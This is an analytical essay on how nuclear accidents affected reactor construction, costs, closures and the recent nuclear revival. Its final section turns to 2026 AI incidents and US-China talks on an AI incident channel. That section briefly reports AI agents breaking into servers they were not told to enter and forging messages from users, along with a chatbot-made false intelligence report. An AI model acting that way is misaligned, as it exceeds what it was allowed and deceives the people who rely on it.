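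Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked more closely at where the extra money went. They first found that, across 107 American reactors, the cost of a new reactor more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders gain experience. To check whether the average hid some successful designs, they looked separately at the four standard designs that utilities had built most. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

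They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 parts and tracked each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as off-site engineering, supervision of workers and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise. A 1988 government account blamed the indirect costs on increasing safety rules, repeated design changes in response, the need to redo finished work, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and falling morale.

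Many of these problems could have followed from Three Mile Island, but the figures start in 1976, three years before the accident, and do not separate older rules from newer ones. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explain only part of that increase. Another part came from workers on site becoming much less productive, which had little to do with safety. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* also attributes only some of the excess cost to changes in safety regulation. The accident can be responsible for only part of that share, since many of the rules were older.

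### What Chernobyl changed

Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, studied how Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a smaller 1969 accident at Lucens, Switzerland, affected the amount of reactor capacity that 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, but the other two accidents did not. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect only in the United States.

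For each country, Csereklyei tested many possible lengths for an accident's effect and kept the one that best fitted the data. This makes an effect easier to find, so the lack of a worldwide effect from Three Mile Island is convincing, but the size of the Chernobyl effect deserves more caution. Her American result is also weaker evidence of the accident's effect than it sounds, because construction starts follow orders by several years and would have dried up around 1979 or soon after even without an accident. However, utilities were still waiting for permission to build nine of the 16 reactors they cancelled in 1980.

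*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study of the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant, makes a larger claim about Chernobyl. It compares the yearly net change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after the accident. It counts 15 of the countries as democracies, based on their political systems in 1985. Those 15 countries had 294 of the world's 363 reactors at the time.

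The table gives the change after Chernobyl in the number of reactors that an average country added each year:

| Countries | Simple comparison | Allowing for income per person | Allowing for each country's own trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

All of these changes except the +0.01 are statistically significant. The average democracy was adding about one reactor a year just before the accident, and fewer than one every two years soon afterwards. The slowdown in other countries was much smaller and appears only after allowing for income or existing trends.

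Makarin and colleagues think that fossil-fuel companies and miners' unions used the fear after Chernobyl to turn democratic governments against nuclear power, their competitor. In the US Congress, campaign donations from fossil-fuel firms were associated with more votes against nuclear power after the accident but not before it, and the association was strongest on close votes. Those firms also increased their donations by about 40% relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate is imprecise.

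In 1987, some months after Chernobyl and before a general election, British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power than other members did. A sudden concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation, because they did not talk more about health or clean air in general. The unions already had reason to oppose nuclear power, since the Conservative government had just defeated a long miners' strike and saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. The accident gave them what Kingdon calls a policy window, an opportunity to push for a policy they already wanted.

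This is decent evidence that interest groups exploited Chernobyl, but it does not show that they stopped many reactors. The British members were making speeches on a subject that parliament rarely voted on. The United States had hardly any planned reactors left for Congress to discourage.

The estimates of lost reactors have a more serious problem. Makarin and colleagues multiply the simple worldwide effect by the number of countries and years:

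0.301 fewer reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years = about 389 reactors

By extending earlier trends, they estimate that about 173 of the lost reactors would have been in the United States. But the number of operating reactors reflects orders placed ten or more years earlier. At the end of 1985, four months before Chernobyl, American utilities had only 35 unfinished reactors and had ordered none since 1978. They later completed 23 of the 35, so Chernobyl can have stopped at most 12 American reactors already on order. The rest of the 173 would have had to come from new orders, which had not begun to recover before the accident.

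The same problem may affect the comparison between democracies and other countries. Democracies were mostly rich, had built many reactors early, and by the 1980s had slower growth in demand for electricity. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) reports an earlier finding that economic development is associated with more reactor construction. Controlling for income per person accounts for how rich a country is, but not for whether it needs more power. The comparison also has no group of countries unaffected by Chernobyl, so its estimate of the accident's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1986, such as the fall in oil prices.

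Chernobyl could still have reduced the number of operating reactors quickly by delaying plants that were nearly finished. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that longer construction delays in democracies drove the slowdown, and that the slowdown was larger in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel. The second finding fits the argument about interest groups, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a country with plenty of coal or gas gives up less when it abandons nuclear power.

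### Countries that stopped and countries that went on

Austria rejected nuclear power before either accident. In November 1978 its voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. If the vote had taken place five months later, people today would almost certainly attribute the result to Three Mile Island. A society can therefore give up nuclear power without a disaster, though this vote was so close that a small change in opinion would have reversed it.

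Soon after Three Mile Island, Sweden's politicians agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power. When it took place in March 1980, every option on the ballot involved eventually giving up nuclear power. Parliament then decided that the last reactor should close by 2010. But it let utilities finish the reactors they were building, and by 1985 Sweden had twelve in operation, twice as many as at the time of the vote. The accident probably helped to limit the size of the Swedish programme without stopping construction already under way.

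Chernobyl then affected Swedish politics directly. Rain had brought down far more radioactive caesium in some districts than in others, and *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic 2020) compared them. Voters in places with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after accounting for local attitudes to nuclear power before the accident. This is some of the best evidence that Chernobyl itself changed votes, because the weather determined which districts received the fallout. But Sweden had already ruled out building more reactors, so the change in opinion could have little effect on construction.

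Chernobyl was decisive in Italy. In a referendum in November 1987, eighteen months after the accident, Italians voted on details such as who could choose the sites of power stations, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. By 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors, and it converted a nuclear plant under construction to burn fossil fuels. Italy could stop without losing much of its electricity supply because it had few reactors in service.

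France reacted differently to the oil crisis that had ended the American boom. It burned a lot of imported oil to make electricity and had little fuel of its own, so in 1974 its government decided to build reactors as quickly as possible. A state-owned company built them to a few standard designs. France had 43 reactors in 1985 and 58 by the early 2000s. Building slowed in the 1990s mainly because nuclear power already supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

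Japan also depended on imported fuel, and it kept opening reactors for more than two decades after Chernobyl. It had 54 when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. South Korea opened its first commercial reactor in 1978 and had about 20 by 2011. Its demand for electricity was growing much faster than America's, so a new reactor was unlikely to stand idle.

France and Japan kept building reactors, which counts against the idea that democracies were especially likely to stop. Makarin and colleagues classify both as democracies, and South Korea as a non-democracy because of its government in 1985. South Korea became a democracy two years later and also kept building. All three governments strongly supported nuclear power and had few other fuels to rely on, which seems to have mattered more than whether voters could object.

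Countries close to Chernobyl were not more likely to give up nuclear power. The Kennan Institute, which studies the region, says the countries nearest to the accident seem less affected by the memory of it. Ukraine itself came to get more than half of its electricity from reactors. In Finland, which also received fallout, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl, but the country later ordered another reactor.

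### How much of the halt the accidents explain

In the United States, reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to two in 1978, before either accident. On the estimates above, Three Mile Island may have caused 8 to 21 of the country's 124 cancellations (about 6% to 17%), plus an unknown number after 1982. It also caused some of the rise in the cost of the reactors that utilities finished.

It is hardest to judge why orders never recovered. Utilities had been ordering about three reactors a year before the accident, but Koomey and Hultman note that they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so continuing at that pace would probably have added few working reactors. High interest rates and spare capacity were enough to prevent a recovery in the early 1980s. As those problems eased, the accident may have mattered more, because investors remembered how much money utilities had lost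 on reactors that regulators had delayed, but nobody has found a good way to measure this effect.

Outside the United States, Three Mile Island seems to have had little effect on reactor building, except partly in Sweden. Chernobyl explains nearly all of Italy's decision to stop and probably a fair part of the slowdown elsewhere in western Europe. It explains very little in France, Japan or South Korea, and nothing in Austria. Csereklyei's finding that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide is believable, but the figure of 389 lost reactors is much too high to use as an estimate.

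Accidents were most likely to end nuclear programmes that were already weak. Even Chernobyl did not stop construction in countries that needed the power and whose governments were committed to reactors. CNAS's warning that an accident could turn the public against AI relies on American opinion about nuclear power, but American utilities had lost interest in new reactors mostly for economic reasons. Italy is a better example of a country giving up a technology because of an accident, and that accident happened abroad, in a type of reactor Italy did not use.

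## Was the nuclear halt an overcorrection, and has it lasted?

The nuclear halt was an overcorrection if the power sources used instead did more harm than the accidents and waste from additional reactors would have done. After the accidents, governments and companies tightened the rules for working reactors, closed some of them, and built few new ones. These responses had different benefits and drawbacks, and the best evidence is on the effects of the closures.

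### What replaces a reactor

A large reactor has a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts and runs about 90% of the time, so in a year it produces:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 90% = 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) estimates how many people each energy source kills, through accidents and air pollution, for every terawatt-hour. Multiplying its rates by the reactor's output gives:

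| Source of the electricity | Deaths per TWh | Deaths a year | Deaths over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 | 7,800 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 | 880 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.3 | 13 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.2 | 6 |

The fossil-fuel rates come from a 2007 study and vary a lot between countries. Other estimates for coal run from 15 deaths per TWh in the United States to 160 in China.

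Nuclear power's death rate depends on how many people Chernobyl killed. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh since the 1950s. Spread over that output, the cancer agency IARC's prediction of 16,000 deaths comes to 0.16 deaths per TWh, and Greenpeace's prediction of 93,000 comes to 0.93. Even Greenpeace's figure is a third of the rate for gas and a small fraction of that for coal. Either figure would make nuclear power deadlier than wind or solar.

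Anthropocene Institute's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), a pro-nuclear paper, describes a hypothetical coal plant with the capacity of Chernobyl's four reactors, running 70% of the time. At Our World in Data's death rate for coal, the plant would kill about 570 people a year without any accident. Its total would pass the WHO's figure of 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl after seven years and IARC's 16,000 after 28.

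Reactor accidents also do harm besides causing deaths. Makarin and colleagues report that Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences of Chernobyl in 1991. Britain restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms because of the accident, in some cases until 2012. But a coal plant that replaced the reactor would also do harm beyond the deaths in the table, because it would emit around 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

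In the 1980s an American utility that needed power and lacked a reactor usually burned more coal, so restraint could easily do more harm than good. A utility that builds wind and solar farms today does little harm to health by avoiding reactors, provided that it can cover windless nights without fossil fuels, which is still difficult. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* models the existing American grid without nuclear power and finds that coal, gas and oil plants would fill the gap. But many of the reactors that American utilities cancelled needed no replacement, because demand had slowed.

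### What happened where reactors closed

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shut its two nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, after the NRC had tightened its inspections in response to Three Mile Island. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, compared power output, air pollution and birth records in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. Coal plants replaced the lost electricity almost exactly. One of them, Paradise in Kentucky, raised its output by about 27%, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. Babies born near the plants that increased their output most weighed about 134 grams (roughly 5%) less than before. An epidemiologist compared this to the effect of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day during pregnancy. Birth weights did not change near coal plants whose output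 had stayed the same.

TVA did have safety reasons for the shutdown, though. Inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and a contractor concluded that operators might be unable to shut Sequoyah down safely in an accident. TVA may have been right to close both plants even though the closures harmed babies. The harm came partly from regulating reactors much more tightly than the coal plants that replaced them. Severnini's model suggests another remedy, which is to limit coal pollution as strictly as the NRC limited reactor risk.

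Japan shut all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and imported fossil fuels instead. Household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied how the higher prices affected health in 21 cities in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2019). Regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so their prices rose by different amounts and at different times. A 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%. Freezing weather became deadlier as prices rose, probably because people heated their homes less.

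Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, and scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationally. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and a count of 1,232 from the evacuation. Those add up to 1,362, slightly more than the estimate for the cities alone, so their conclusion that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident depends on the scaling.

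That step is the weakest part of the study. The effect appeared only below 0°C. Sapporo, in the far north, had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while most of the other cities had fewer than 100. It has roughly a twentieth of the people in the sample but more than half of their exposure to freezing weather. Households there are also more likely to heat with kerosene. The link between prices and deaths held up when Neidell and colleagues left out the northern regions, but the number of deaths is much less certain. On the other hand, they did not count deaths from the extra air pollution.

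Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effect in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* by training a model on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, and they put the cost at $12.2 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The savings from lower accident risk and less waste came to only $0.2 billion.

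The 2022 article by Jarvis and colleagues lowers the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or roughly 400 a year. The estimates differ by a factor of two or three, but all are large.

Would the closures have been worthwhile as insurance against a German Fukushima? The 2020 paper assumes that they brought reactor closures forward over 21 years and that such an accident would cost $750 billion, the top of the range it cites:

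$12 billion a year × 21 years ÷ $750 billion = about 33%

The closures would break even only if the reactors otherwise had a one-in-three chance of such an accident. With the lower costs from 2022, the required chance falls to between 10% and 25%. The world has had two accidents of the highest severity in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors running for 21 years would have about a 2% chance of one. Someone could still prefer to pay this high price for certainty.

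In a 2015 survey, 81% of German voters favoured the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that memories of Chernobyl help to explain this, and that deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to particular coal plants. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

These closures are the clearest cases of overcorrection. The companies had already paid to build the reactors, which were cheap to run, and coal was available to replace them. Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

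### The reactors nobody built

It is much harder to say what the world lost by not building reactors. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life, using satellite data on air pollution near nuclear plants:

389 missing plants × 816,058 life-years each = about 318 million

The number of missing plants is much too high because it includes American reactors that utilities had little intention of ordering. The second number also looks too high. At the rates above, replacing one large reactor with coal causes about 194 deaths a year. If each death takes away ten years of life, that is about 74,000 life-years over 38 years, less than a tenth of their figure. One reason may be that they measure the effect of a whole plant, which often has several reactors, but multiply it by a number of missing reactors. Their pollution data also begin in 2001.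 They say that nobody should take the total literally and that they cannot put a value on the accidents avoided.

They also found that restraint may have made the remaining reactors less safe. Because democracies built so few new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement. After Chernobyl, the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Older designs have an estimated 1,000 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 3 to 60 for the newer designs that could have replaced them. These are engineers' calculations, because no design has run long enough to test them.

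### What the safety reforms achieved

Two weeks after Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its October 1979 report put most of the blame on people. The equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if poor training, instructions and control room design had not led the operators to misread it. Another plant had already had a similar valve failure, but nobody had passed on the lesson effectively. The commission called for better training, a reorganised Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an industry that set and policed its own standards. It did not conclude that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue.

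The industry created its own policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within weeks. INPO sends a team of experienced engineers to each plant about every two years and grades it. It does not publish the grades, but the heads of the other utilities hear them at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums. Utilities accept this because an accident at the worst plant would hurt all of them.

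INPO's private criticism needed the backing of a regulator willing to close plants. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that the managers were at fault, and the top executives left. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989, has less power than INPO because its members answer to many different governments and it can do little to a company that ignores its advice.

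After Chernobyl, operators also improved the remaining reactors of the same type, and countries installed systems that could shut a reactor down faster, according to GZERO Media (2026).

American plants became much more reliable. They produced about 58% of their maximum possible output in 1985 and about 90% by the early 2000s. For a fleet of roughly 100,000 megawatts, that increase equals the output of about 35 new reactors. Emergency shutdowns became rare, and no American reactor has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

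INPO and the NRC deserve only part of the credit for the gain. Makarin and colleagues cite research that attributes some of it to the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s, which gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. That research found no sign that safety suffered. INPO and the NRC also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

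These reforms may well have saved more than they cost, since safer plants were also more productive. They did not depend on stopping construction, so their success does little to justify the halt. But some of the new rules made reactors more expensive to finish, and it is hard to tell which rules were useful.

### The dispute over low doses

Critics of nuclear regulation focus on two principles. One is the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose of radiation carries some risk. The other, known as ALARA, requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when those doses are already below the legal limit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on both.

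The critics say cells repair small amounts of damage, and that people in places with high natural radiation, such as parts of Kerala in India, do not clearly get more cancer. The Anthropocene Institute stresses that there is little direct evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts. Without a threshold, the critics argue, operators can never be sure they have done enough, and the public learns to fear harmless doses. They point to Fukushima, where the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation is expected to. That comparison is a little unfair, because the projection of 130 radiation deaths is for a population that had already moved away.

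The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, defends both principles in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argues that governments are weakening nuclear safety standards to supply AI companies with power, and that the evidence on radiation does not justify this. The largest study of nuclear workers, published in 2023, supports that view. It followed about 310,000 people in France, Britain and the United States. Its results imply that a worker who accumulates 100 millisieverts over a career is about 5% more likely to die of a solid cancer, and the risk per unit of dose did not fall at lower doses. An increase that small is hard to separate from the effects of smoking and other habits, on which the study had no direct data. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model, saying the evidence did not justify a change.

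Critics of ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") usually give too little weight to the word "reasonably". The NRC's cost-benefit guidance values each person-rem of avoided dose at about $5,200. Under the linear model, that is about $9 million per cancer death avoided, close to the $7.9 million that Jarvis and colleagues used for a German life. ALARA as written is therefore not extravagant. It can become so if inspectors demand more than the guidance implies, which is what the critics are really objecting to.

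Coal is much worse than nuclear power even if small doses of radiation kill, as all the larger predictions of deaths from Chernobyl already assume. A government can therefore accept the linear model and still build reactors, provided that it takes small risks from air pollution just as seriously.

### Building again after a long gap

No law stopped American utilities from ordering reactors after 1979. In the 2000s Congress offered them loan guarantees and tax credits, and the NRC later licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities began building four of them and finished two. Meanwhile, gas had become cheap, demand for electricity had stopped growing, and Fukushima had made investors more cautious. Permission alone did not bring the industry back, though critics who blame a regulatory ratchet can say that the rules had already made reactors too expensive.

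The two finished reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners expected them to cost $14 billion and to open in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina spent about $9 billion before giving up in 2017, the year Westinghouse, which designed both, went bankrupt.

Much of this resulted from the halt in construction. Builders started before they had finished the detailed design. Factories delivered faulty parts, and few of the workers or managers had ever built a reactor. China, which never stopped, has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues. Differences in wages and accounting between the two countries cannot explain a more than eightfold gap in cost. Vogtle's second reactor went more smoothly than its first, which suggests that the skills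 can be relearned, but its builders had no next reactor to work on.

### The revival so far

In orders issued in May 2025, Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400,000 megawatts by 2050. He also directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. Reaching the 2050 goal would mean adding about 12,000 megawatts, or roughly twelve large reactors, every year for 25 years. The United States added about four reactors a year from 1983 to 1990, when it was finishing those ordered during the boom.

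The American projects are at very different stages:

| Project | What it is | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | New large reactors | Running since 2023 and 2024 |
| Palisades, Michigan | Restart of a plant closed in 2022 | NRC restored its operating status in August 2025, but it missed its target of restarting that year |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | Restart of a reactor closed in 2019 | Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy its power for 20 years; the owner aims to restart it in 2027 |
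| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Restart of a plant closed in 2020 | Google agreed in 2025 to buy power; planned for 2029 |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | New reactor of an advanced design | NRC issued a construction permit in 2026 |
| Small reactors for Google, Amazon and Meta | New designs | Agreements for the 2030s |
| Ten large reactors | New | A presidential target |

The three restarts would add about 2,200 megawatts, or a little over 2% of existing American nuclear capacity. Few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart. The Three Mile Island reactor due to restart was undamaged when the one beside it melted down. It ran for decades afterwards and closed because it was losing money in competition with cheap gas.

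AI has given the nuclear industry customers who will pay extra for steady power. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, an increase equal to the output of about 67 large reactors. But a company can build a data centre in two or three years, and the new reactors at Vogtle took more than ten. New reactors can do little to meet that demand before the mid-2030s, so gas and renewables will have to supply most of it. If AI companies need less power than they expect, utilities could repeat the mistake of the early 1970s, when they ordered reactors for demand that never came.

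Other countries have changed their policies too. The National (2026) gives the need to cut carbon emissions as one reason for the renewed interest in nuclear power. Deschenes listed four countries alongside Germany as planning to give up nuclear power. South Korea has dropped its plan, Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Switzerland's government has proposed lifting its ban on new reactors, but Spain still plans to close its plants. Italy's government has drafted a law to allow nuclear power again, but no reactor is under construction there. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

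Japan has made more progress because it still had reactors to restart. By early 2026 it had about 15 running, compared with 37 at the time of the Fukushima accident. One of them, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was the first that the Fukushima plant's owner had restarted since the accident. The restarts were slow because each reactor had to meet stricter safety standards and local politicians had to agree.

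The halt was never complete worldwide. Nuclear plants produced a record amount of electricity in 2024, slightly more than in 2006. But total demand grew much faster, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%. About half of the 60 to 70 reactors under construction in 2025 were in China.

The revival could also weaken the institutions that made reactors safer. Weeks after signing his orders, Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. Lovering reports in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that an official working on the new rules told colleagues to assume the NRC would do whatever the administration told it to. She fears that such politics could turn the public against nuclear power. American support rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in a 2025 Gallup poll, but another serious accident would test it. If investigators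 then found that the regulator had approved a reactor under political pressure, the case for a halt would be stronger than it was in 1979.

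## Can AI incidents bring restraint between the United States and China?

AI incidents have so far contributed to one modest agreement between the United States and China, and to no limit on AI itself. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". This is the AI agreement that most closely resembles the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis. But the 1963 hotline was carrying messages within three months of the agreement to create it, and there is no public sign yet that the AI channel works.

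### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. They were relying on an intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). They relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

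*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, retells CNN's account in more detail. The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, then had AI write up the findings. The report circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and troops were getting ready to board when a closer review showed that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

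Neither government has confirmed any of this. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman claimed not to know about it, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The remark about a war is the least certain part of the story. In 1993 American intelligence, without using AI, wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship called the *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States shadowed the ship for weeks, and a search in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. The boarding in 2026 might also have ended without fighting between them, although American forces were already at war in the region.

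AI also made none of the decisions. People believed the report and planned the operation, and a person caught the mistake, much as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. But a chatbot can turn a wrong guess into a polished report in minutes, which leaves less time to question it before commanders act. Shen Yi, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the danger comes when armies put speed ahead of checking.

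### Agents that nobody told to break in

The other incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers and networks with little step-by-step direction. In 2026 agents broke into computer systems that their operators had not told them to enter. Huxiu mentions an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents that forged messages from users. It also cites CLTR, a British research group that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August, including 306 in July. Such a count depends on what companies disclose and researchers notice, so part of any rise may come from closer attention.

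These incidents worried people in both countries. In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), Kevin Xu, the founder of an American technology hedge fund, saw "more similarities than differences" between the two countries on AI safety. An agent that can break into a company's servers by mistake can also break into servers in another country.

### What the two governments agreed in September

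On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng for eight hours in Manhattan. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chip export controls were not on the agenda. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

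Six days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments published what they had agreed. The American text is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one came from the State Council. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
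| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree[d] on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree[d] to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

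President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," so the American text does not refer only to systems far more capable than people. The two versions otherwise differ little. Both describe a channel that the governments still had to build, and neither defines "incident."

The notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl in 1986 specifies which accidents a country must report and what it must tell its neighbours. In some ways it is a better model for AI than the 1963 hotline, which lets leaders talk in any emergency but does not oblige them to report anything.

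The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That memorandum might matter more than the AI channel in an incident like the one with the ship, because the armed forces would handle such an incident.

### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to a Chinese-language report of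 the speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik, he described the channel as still being set up. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese side had similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, draws on a source close to the Chinese negotiators. It sets out three tasks for the November dialogue:

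- agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control
- decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what follows if a country fails to report
- bring more countries into the discussion

The second task would turn the channel into something like the 1986 treaty. Yuyuan Tantian adds that reports would build up a record of cases, and that nobody can learn how the risks are changing without one.

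Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), a news aggregator's summary, doesn't say what the guardrails are. As of 28 November neither government had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

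The agreement may be broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in Lima in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described it at one point as covering any military decision, and at another as covering the launch of a "major military operation". Neither version would have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because people were involved at every stage.

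It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. AsiaOne does not list a meeting among the results Bessent described. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption to an article by Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. It is also unclear whether the channel is working, and neither government is known to have used it. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

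### Did the incidents cause the agreement?

Huxiu notes that CNN published its story about the ship on 18 September, the Manhattan talks took place on 20 September, and the agreement came out on 26 September. It adds that neither government has linked the ship to the talks.

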